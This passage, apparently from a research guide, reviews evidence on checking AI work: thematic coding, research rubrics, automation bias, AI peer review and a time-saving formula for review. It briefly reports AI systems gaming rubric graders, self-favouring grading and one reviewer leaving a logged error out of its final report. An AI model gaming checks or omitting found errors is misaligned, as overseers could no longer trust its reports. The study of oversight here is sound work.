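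A sample of 21 quotations with no invented ones is compatible with an invention rate of up to about 14%, by the 3/n rule. Four of the 21 left out some of the speaker's words. De Paoli compares this to the ellipsis that researchers use when they shorten a quotation, but the example in the paper has no dots to mark the gap, so a reader would think the person had said exactly those words.

Genuine quotations don't show that a theme is good. Most studies therefore compare AI coding with human coding, but high agreement can be almost meaningless. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026), three AI tools and two people applied ten codes to a focus group's discussion. The tools agreed with an expert panel on 93.5% of the decisions, and the people agreed with it on 92.7%. But the panel had used each code on only 7.8% of the passages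 on average, so an analyst who never used any code would have agreed with it on 92.2%. The tools found 30% of the codes the panel had assigned, and the people found 34%. The tools were about as good as the people at this task, but neither came close to reproducing the panel's reading.

When the tools had to find their own themes, only one of the three came close enough to the human analysts to pass the study's test. Invented or irrelevant quotations were rare, at 1.2%. Hill and colleagues describe the panel's coding as a consensus, not an objective truth.

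### Why agreement between coders is not proof

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between coders measures the quality of their coding. Three people and five AI models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI service, choosing from 72 codes. The team measured agreement with the *Jaccard index*, the number of codes two coders share divided by the total number of different codes they used. If one coder chooses A and B and the other chooses B and C, the index is 1/3. The index averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which researchers would usually take as a sign that the models had coded badly.

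An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the researcher preferred the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on all the comparisons, two models ranked above two of the three people.

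One likely reason for the gap is that the people had trained together. They discussed difficult cases over three rounds and wrote down how to handle them. This teaches coders to agree even if their rule is a bad one. For example, a teacher might ask for a text in simpler words. Coders who have decided to use the code "student needs" only when a teacher names a need will all leave it out, and their perfect agreement will hide a questionable interpretation. Liu and colleagues found that for several codes, the expert rejected the people's interpretation and preferred the models'. For other codes, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert often approved of neither.

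The expert's preferences aren't ground truth either, because they come from one person. In the study by Martinez Montes and colleagues, four experts compared human and AI codes for 24 passages from interviews with software engineers. They chose the AI's codes in 58 of 95 decisions, or 61%. But one expert chose them in 20 of 23 decisions, and the other three chose them in 38 of 72, or 53%. All four agreed on only five passages. If each expert had chosen the AI's codes at random, but as often as they actually did, all four would have agreed on about three.

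Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that short, clear wording explains part of the preference for AI codes, some of which missed part of the speaker's intent. The models scored lowest on balancing surface meaning with deeper meaning. Those models are from 2025 or earlier, but a reviewer should still look for this weakness, because a label that repeats the speaker's words is easy to accept.

Other comparisons also suggest a loss of detail. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes an AI workflow that produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, 2025) reports that GPT-4o stopped finding new codes after 10 to 20 interviews, whereas the human analysis needed at least 90 to reach that point. It seems more likely that the model fitted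 later interviews into codes it already had than that it was more efficient, because its analysis, though cheaper, was less specific and less deep.

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) uses two criteria that a reviewer can apply. A code should interpret the passage rather than only paraphrase it, and it should keep the speaker's meaning. The theme "Waiting for a stable life" might fail the second criterion if several people said they were happy alone and weren't waiting for anything. The reviewer should therefore read some interviews that aren't quoted under the theme.

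### The dispute over AI in reflexive analysis

Some qualitative researchers object to AI coding on principle. In the letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that methods such as reflexive thematic analysis need a human researcher. In reflexive thematic analysis, researchers examine how their own background and assumptions shape their reading, and treat that subjectivity as part of the analysis. Glessmer (2026) lists the letter's three grounds: AI can't make meaning, people should do qualitative research, and AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The objection applies to every phase, including the first round of coding.

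On this view, it is a mistake to look for the correct codes. A later post by Glessmer (2026) quotes the position that coding can never be accurate, because meaning is not fixed in the data. Two researchers can produce different themes from the same interviews without either being wrong, so a high agreement score would add nothing.

Several researchers have replied that these concerns don't justify a complete ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue for critical and responsible use. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the letter's main worries but distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer think language models can support reflexive work, partly because they take account of context. De Paoli regards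 the claim that only humans can interpret as a philosophical assumption, and wants experiments on what people and AI can do together.

AI can serve as a second reader. The researcher codes the interviews first, then asks the AI to code them separately and looks at where the two sets of codes differ. A difference may point to a passage the researcher overlooked or an assumption they hadn't noticed. The researcher decides what to change and can explain why. The order of coding matters for the same reason as in the five-step procedure.

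The experiments can't settle the whole dispute. AI-written themes, however good, don't serve an analysis meant to record how a particular researcher came to understand the interviews. But many interview studies also make claims about the people in them, such as that parents felt judged by their doctors. Whether a person or an AI wrote such a claim, other people can challenge it by finding interviews that contradict it. The letter's argument about method is therefore strongest for reflexive analysis and much weaker for studies that use interviews mainly to find out what people experienced.

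### Rubrics for open questions

A rubric can make part of an open question checkable. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to test AI systems that search the web and write long reports. It turned each of 132 published expert articles into a research task. The systems were not supposed to consult the original article, so they had to reach its findings from other sources.

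An AI model drafted the rubrics from the articles. Li and colleagues then used each rubric to grade its source article, and had the model redraft the rubric if the article passed fewer than 90% of the items on information or analysis. Annotators removed redundant and ambiguous items, and experts spent more than 400 hours revising the rest. The final rubrics have 9,430 yes-or-no items, about 71 per task, grouped into information, analysis and presentation.

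The items a grader checks are specific. If an article explains why small cities lose workers, a report must state the article's reason, a mismatch in the kinds of jobs available. A grader without special knowledge can check for that. If the item only said "gives reasons", a report could pass with a plausible but invented reason.

The best system in the original test, OpenAI's deep research tool based on o3, passed 45% of the items. It passed 89% of the presentation items, but only 50% of the analysis items and 40% of the information items. A report can therefore look finished even when more than half of the expected content is missing. Scores have since risen. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses a slightly smaller set of tasks, is 56.1%, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 61.95% for their system, DuMate-DeepResearch.

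These scores measure how much of an expert's article a system can reconstruct. If a report argued that small cities lose workers because of poor schools, it would fail the item about jobs even if it was right and the article was wrong. An original finding missing from the article would earn no marks. The score is the share of items passed, so an item about putting gold prices in a table counts as much as one about a main conclusion. A report can also add a false conclusion without losing marks, unless an item rules it out.

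The rubric doesn't test the choice of question either, because the task supplies it. Jing notes that *DeepResearch Bench II* requires a system to find evidence and draw conclusions within the given task, but never to decide whether the question needs changing. Historians often make progress by changing the question. *DeepResearch Bench II* also leaves out articles whose findings depend on physical experiments or complicated data mining, so its scores are poor evidence of how well a system interprets laboratory results.

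A reviewer can write a short rubric for a single report. For the marriage analysis, the rubric might require the report to state whether it includes people who never married, compare regions with similar education but different rents, and name a result that would count against housing costs as an explanation. A colleague who isn't a demographer could check all three, leaving the demographer more time to judge whether the comparison is convincing.

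### How far rubrics can go

Rubrics may come to cover more of this work because they are becoming easier to produce and less dependent on one expert's answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 44,102 automatically built items for 144 research questions, about 306 per question. *RubricAtlas* (2026) describes a way to compare many expert reports of the same type and extract the analyses they usually contain. A reviewer could use such a list to notice what a new report has left out, even if no expert has written about that subject. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has more than 2,500 criteria written by experts, some of which cover how an answer synthesizes information and whether it meets requirements that the question only implies.

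However, adding items to a rubric doesn't necessarily make it test harder things. Huang and colleagues built their items from Wikipedia to measure how broadly and deeply a report covers a subject, and the best system scored 57%. A report could cover everything Wikipedia says about its subject and still draw the wrong conclusion. *RubricAtlas* treats the validity of an argument separately, because its general rules for judging arguments need more testing before they can count towards a score. If developers train systems to satisfy a rubric, the systems may also learn to game the grader, since mentioning a rival explanation is easier than dealing with it properly.

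Reviewers will probably be able to use rubrics for much of their routine work in fields where experts repeatedly ask similar questions. If demographers agree that every study of marriage and rents should account for education, anyone can check whether a report does so, and reviewers will no longer have to think of it themselves. They will still have to judge whether the adjustment was right for the study. If an AI system proposes a cause that no demographer has considered before, no existing rubric will include it, so someone will have to find a rival explanation and work out what each explanation predicts.

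## How often human and AI reviewers catch errors

The checks in the previous sections protect a researcher only from errors the reviewer notices. Researchers usually measure how many errors a reviewer notices by planting known errors in a piece of work and counting how many the reviewer reports. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the detection rate may not be the same for both. Organisations often skip this test. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studied how education experts correct wrong marks says that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

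### Automation bias

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's answer even when one's own evidence contradicts it. People with this bias follow incorrect advice and miss problems that the machine did not flag.

Training in AI does not seem to stop people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, part of the gap may come from the help the good advice gave.

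*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) used a task closer to research, in which marketing and sales staff judged AI analyses of marketing data. They had plain-language explanations of the code, repeated reminders that the AI was often wrong, and instructions to look for mistakes. They still frequently missed flaws serious enough to affect a business decision, and many of those flaws took no technical knowledge to recognise.

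People also miss errors when the correct answer is in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked values that an AI system had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, with the tables visible to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A review form that takes one click to accept a value and several to change it will probably let more errors through. *Bias in the Loop* also reports that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

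### What helps people catch more errors

Expertise in the subject helps reviewers catch errors, although its effect is hard to separate from that of motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers also have a reason to finish quickly.

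In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than members of the public of following a wrong AI recommendation on an identification task (95% interval 19 to 81%). This comparison has the same difficulty, because the difference may come from their training or from their attitude to the task.

The Transmitter describes an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

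Another safeguard is for reviewers to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine switches corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so the experts would have made nine fewer mistakes by never switching. The 38 are 7% of all assessments, but the rate after wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right.

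*Trusting the Tool* cites experiments showing that an AI's explanation can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A link to the right table row therefore helps a reviewer of extracted data more than a paragraph about how the AI found the number.

An outside opinion on each answer may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. As a warning, some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal can also mislead doctors if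 the three models share ChatGPT's mistake.

Giving each reviewer fewer items should also help, but the evidence is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that concluded people skip independent checks most when they have a lot to attend to. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent among the pathology experts, but it made the resulting errors larger. In the pilot described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026), teams wrote empirical papers with several AI tools, which produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it together.

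### When people and AI work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was the better one, and better than the person when the person was.

A short calculation shows how a reviewer can make good work worse. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches and fixes 60 of those, but also changes 8% of the 900 correct answers, which adds 72 errors. The final set has 40 + 72 = 112 errors, more than before the review. If q is the error rate, d the detection rate and f the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes, review reduces the number of errors only when

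d × q > f × (1 − q).

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and the AI gets 10% of answers wrong, review reduces the total number of errors only when f, the share of correct answers that reviewers wrongly change, is below 6.7%. If the AI gets only 2% wrong, f has to be below 1.2%. As AI systems improve, reviewers need to be more careful about what they change. They can recheck the evidence before each correction, or mark the answer as doubtful and let a colleague decide.

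Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments that are older than today's models. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but the study had only 20 runs per condition and treats its findings on how people and AI interact as exploratory.

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams during 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper, find errors in its code or data, and propose two further checks of its conclusions. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

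| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good checks | 29 | 30 | 22 |

Brodeur and colleagues counted an error as major if it could affect the claims the paper tested. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that teams with ChatGPT reported more false errors.

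It isn't clear why ChatGPT's users missed more. Over-reliance doesn't seem to explain it, because the heaviest users found slightly more errors than the light users, though the difference wasn't significant. Much of the human-only advantage came from teams that used the statistics program Stata. The participants also had no reward for doing well, since all became co-authors regardless of their results.

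The AI-led result is out of date. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 39 tasks that required running a paper's code and recovering its results. The best agent completed all of them, and the next four completed 97%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) reports that the agents Claude Code and Codex could reproduce a large share of the findings in 221 tasks.

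Nadgir and colleagues also ran an experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions by hand and 25 with an agent based on GPT-5.4. The manual sessions took 2.11 times as long, and five of those sessions ran out of time. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone found errors in the papers, so it can't show whether people with newer models still miss major errors.

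Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and found that the agents' reported confidence was no better than guessing at separating correct results from wrong ones, so reviewers could not have used it to choose which results to check. The agents completed 93% of tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%.

### AI systems as reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted a total of 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools caught them. The best system, GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting, caught 71% of the errors (95% interval 61 to 79%). The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30%. Litvak cites a similar experiment across eight research fields, in which the best system caught 71.6%.

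Litvak's 71% for GPT-5.5 comes from planted errors and may not hold for natural ones. The first set of planted errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. An AI model also classified which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its classifications.

Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without this information, a careful reader would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and published the best one. No system raised this question, though a rubric could have prompted it.

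Other tests found much lower rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one planted error each. Its own system caught 27%, and three others caught between 15 and 21%. Its system sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so the log is worth searching if it is available. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. Two older models with downloadable weights caught 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures. Half of the reviews by models given only the text described figures the models had never seen.

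Those models are weaker than the best current ones, but the instruction is easy to reuse. "Compare every number in the abstract with the tables" gives a model more specific guidance than "review this paper".

False alarms are harder to measure, because someone has to judge every comment. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors per paper. Some of the other comments surely concern real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check how many. With no extra reasoning, the same model made 704 comments and caught fewer errors. A system can raise its detection rate by objecting to everything, so a buyer should ask for its false-alarm rate as well.

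*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but judged them more likely than the human reviews to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors.

There is less evidence on how often reviewers catch errors in proofs written in ordinary prose. Aletheia's AI verifier passed many wrong answers, but calculating its detection rate would also require knowing how many it rejected.

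AI reviewers' scores deserve less trust than their comments. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT and Claude reviewers gave papers average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people. The AI scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.15. Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so a low correlation doesn't prove the AI scores wrong. But Alharbi's two models gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that people had clearly rejected, about the same as to those people had clearly accepted.

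The scores are also easy to inflate. Baumann and colleagues raised them by changing how papers were written, without improving the science. Ananya (2026) reported on the problem for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. If a laboratory uses such a score to decide which reports a person will read, it encourages writing that raises the score without improving the analysis.

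### When reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is most useful when the two miss different things. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss the same errors, both still miss 30%, and the second review adds nothing. Most pairs fall somewhere between. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

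m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 19.5%.

Reviewers who never talk to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 30% overall, and both miss (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15%, nearly all of them hard errors.

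In Litvak's results, GPT-5.5 missed 29 of 100 errors, and other systems caught 22 of those, bringing the total caught to 93. The 11 systems in the main comparison tended to miss the same errors. Seven in 100 escaped them all, compared with about one in 6,500 if their misses had been independent. Running the same model three times found nothing new. Using several systems also adds work, because the 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates.

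Automation bias can lead a person to miss the same errors as the AI. Someone who reads an AI review first may check only the parts it flags. This is another reason to read the work before the AI review.

A model that reviews its own work may also favour it. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this preference among the known biases of AI graders, along with biases related to an answer's length and its place in the order. Hiding who wrote an answer may reduce the favouritism, but it won't help if the model learned a mistake in training, because the model may then both make the mistake and accept it on review. A model from another company is a better reviewer, though it may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

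People can check an AI grader by regrading a small sample of its decisions. In Alharbi's study, one of the two reviewing models also graded both models' reviews, without knowing which model had written each one. Alharbi regraded 63 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 92.1%. Agreement was 89.7% for the grader's own reviews and 95.8% for the other model's. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance, but a large bias would probably have shown up.

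### Whether reviewers need the skill to do the work

People disagree about whether users can oversee AI analyses that they could not do themselves. Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, that this depends on the task. Some checks are easy but limited, while others take nearly as much competence as the work itself. For example, a student who can differentiate can check an integral they could not have found, but judging whether it answers the original question takes much more of the skill needed to set up the problem. Osano's rule is that students should delegate only as much as they can verify independently.

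To make oversight easier, Liu, Li and colleagues propose that AI systems write out their reasoning as separate claims, each with its evidence and limits, so that people can inspect the claims and record which ones they have confirmed. Proof checkers can already verify the steps of a proof without a reader who can follow the argument. For most other work, the proposal still needs testing. A clear layout may not be enough, since the marketing and sales staff had a plain explanation of each analysis and still missed flaws they had the knowledge to see.

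Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that expertise helps people catch errors. Doctors can usually recognise an implausible recommendation because they have their own standards to compare it with, while people without such standards tend to rely on how well the answer reads. This fits the omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test, since a reader has to know what belongs in a paper to notice that it is missing.

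People's skills may also fade as they use AI. Fortune (2025) reports this concern among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help, and cites a survey in which AI made office workers more efficient but less critically engaged with their work. But a survey can't show that anyone lost a skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites more direct evidence from learning experiments, in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

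Optimists point to the calculator, which many teachers feared would ruin pupils' grasp of numbers but on the whole didn't. Osano replies that pupils had learned the basics first, and that they still had to practise formulating problems and explaining results because a calculator could do neither. AI systems can attempt all of these tasks, and a beginner may not notice when the systems fail.

That argument is strongest for students, who may never acquire the skill. An experienced statistician who stops writing code has more skill to draw on, but nobody has established how long it lasts. Osano leaves open whether people must do a kind of work by hand before they can oversee it, or whether mathematics teachers have just always taught in that order. A laboratory can at least watch for a decline by having its reviewers check work with planted errors, without AI help, every few months and comparing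 how many they catch.

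## How much review to give each task

A group that knows roughly how often an AI system gets a task wrong, and how many of the errors its reviewers catch, can estimate whether delegating the task saves time. The number of hours saved is

S = H − P − C − d·e·F − (1 − d)·e·L

where

- H is the time to do the task by hand
- P is the time to instruct the AI
- C is the time to check its output
- e is the error rate, here the chance that the output contains an error that matters
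- d is the detection rate
- F is the time to fix an error that the check catches
- L is the loss from an escaped error, converted into hours.

The group incurs P and C every time. It incurs F only when the reviewer catches an error, and L only when the reviewer misses one.

### Two invented cases

Suppose that fixing a bug and summarizing what a set of results means would each take a researcher four hours by hand. The numbers are invented, except for 42%, which is the share of synthesis statements that experts refuted in the Kosmos evaluation.

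| | Bug fix | Interpretive summary |
|---|---|---|
| H, by hand | 4 | 4 |
| P, instructing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C, checking | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| e, error rate | 20% | 42% |
| d, detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| F, fixing a caught error | 1 | 2 |
| L, loss from an escaped error | 10 | 10 |
| **S, hours saved** | **+3.3** | **−0.9** |

Delegating the bug fix saves over three hours, while delegating the summary wastes almost an hour. More than half of the difference comes from review time, which is 12 minutes for the bug fix because the tests do most of the checking.

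The next table shows S for other values of e and L.

| | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 40 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix, e = 5% | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| Bug fix, e = 20% | +3.3 | +3.3 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Summary, e = 10% | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −14.9 |
| Summary, e = 42% | +0.4 | −0.9 | −6.0 | −66.5 |

At the original error rate, the bug fix is worth delegating unless an escaped error wastes more than about 336 hours. The summary becomes worth delegating if the error rate falls below 24% or if an escaped error wastes less than 4.4 hours. A better model could therefore make the summary worth delegating within a year, and the bug fix would still be worth delegating.

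The result also depends on F. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the same decision, assumes that a worker who catches an error has to redo the whole task. Under that assumption, F would be four hours for the bug fix, and S would fall from 3.3 to 2.7.

### How deep the check should go

Without any check, the hours saved would be H − P − e·L. Comparing this with S shows that a check pays for itself when

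d·e·(L − F) > C.

Checking the bug fix takes 0.2 hours and saves 1.7. Checking the summary takes 2.5 hours but saves only 2.0. Skipping the check doesn't make the summary worthwhile either, because S is still −0.45.

A shorter check might make S positive. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that early checking finds the obvious errors and that each further step, such as recomputing a result or consulting an expert, takes more effort. Suppose half an hour spent on the main claims would catch 40% of the errors in the summary. S would then be +0.4, but 25% of the summaries would still contain an error, compared with 17% after the longer check. The shorter check is therefore better only if ten hours is a realistic estimate of L.

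L should include the losses an error causes other people, which are easy to underestimate. Fahn and Li give the example of Deloitte Australia, which agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee to the government after a 237-page report turned out to contain apparent AI-generated errors. Some losses, such as harm to a patient, can't sensibly be converted into hours. For those, a group can instead limit the share of outputs that go out wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the limit is one output in a thousand, the check has to catch 99.5% of errors.

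A group can use the same inequality to decide when it could stop checking. For the bug fix, the check is no longer worth doing when the error rate is below 0.2/(0.95 × 9), or 2.3%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends supporting any claim that a task needs no review with about 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. This is the 3/n rule solved for n. For the bug fix, the group would need about 130 audits without an error, all on the same kind of task.

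Guessing the error rate instead can lose more time than it saves. In an experiment in the same paper, reviewers checked briefs in which the true error rate was 30%. When told it was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes, since the experiment counted each wrong figure as a loss of 600 minutes. The reviewers received these time values in a prompt and were apparently AI models, so people might react less strongly.

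### People make errors too

The formula so far treats work done by hand as free of errors. If h is the chance that a person's own work would contain an error that nobody catches, working by hand also has an expected loss of h·L, and delegating saves

S + h·L.

Delegating the summary saves time once h, the researcher's own error rate, exceeds about 9%. If the researcher would get one summary in five wrong, delegating saves about an hour instead of losing one.

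Rates of that size are realistic for some research tasks. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites studies suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor. Flemyng et al. (2025) put the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at 13% when one person screens abstracts alone. These rates are per item, so a group can't use them directly as h for a whole task. It should also count the same kinds of error for the AI and the person, for example by counting rounding mistakes for both or for neither.

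### What the time studies found

METR has also run two trials that measured how long real tasks took with and without AI. In the first, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

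With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2 to 39%), which adds about 46 minutes to a four-hour task. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A group that estimates S from its members' impressions could therefore get the sign wrong. It would do better to time a few tasks with AI and a few without.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting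 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

A reanalysis suggests that people can partly predict which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

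Both trials measured the time to finish a task, which includes P, C and most of F but not L. They also used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how much time current models save. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey from the summer of 2026, found that a third of American workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who report saving at least eight hours account for more than half of all the hours saved. These figures are self-reported, and the first METR trial gives good reason to doubt self-reports. Still, the formula would predict such large differences between workers if some jobs are much easier to check than others.

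In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey defines net productivity as the time saved on a draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and attributes the gain partly to standardised tasks whose outputs were easy to evaluate.

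### The verification burden

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article carried by the Kansas Press Association, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh discusses why checking takes more effort than people expect. Feigh uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether an AI's output is accurate and appropriate. Feigh divides this burden into three parts, each of which makes one of the formula's terms harder to estimate.

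The cognitive burden affects C. Writers usually know when a draft is good enough, but reviewers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious place to stop. Feigh compares this with airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they can easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. A fixed list of checks solves part of the problem, because the reviewer can stop at the end of the list.

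When a reviewer finds an error, someone has to correct it and check the work again, so F has to include the time for both.

The motivational burden of checking affects the detection rate, d. Checking often finds nothing, which feels unproductive, and people become less vigilant when a system usually performs well, so d may fall as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate dropped from 20% to 5% while d dropped from 95% to 60%, undetected errors would rise from 1% to 2% of outputs.

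Giving the reviewer an AI assistant doesn't necessarily help. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study of 416 people who caught 36.7% of an AI's errors when working alone and 20.6% when working with an assistant.

Feigh does not claim that checking always cancels the gains from AI, and writes that the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". Tech.co's trade survey, *What Is the AI Rework Tax?*, supports that caution. It reports that reviewing and correcting AI's work takes up 26% of the time businesses think AI saves them. That would leave most of the saving intact, but the businesses estimated both the time saved and the time spent on review, and neither estimate includes the harm from errors that nobody caught.

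### Review levels for six kinds of output

Few groups will calculate S for every task, so the table gives a starting level of review for each kind of output, based on the checks and error rates in earlier sections.

| Output | Best check | What a person must still read | Full or sampled review | When to raise the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Lean's kernel and an independent checker | The theorem's statement and the definitions it uses | Full for the statement, none for formal steps, full for a proof in prose | The statement needs new definitions, or someone wants to reuse a lemma |
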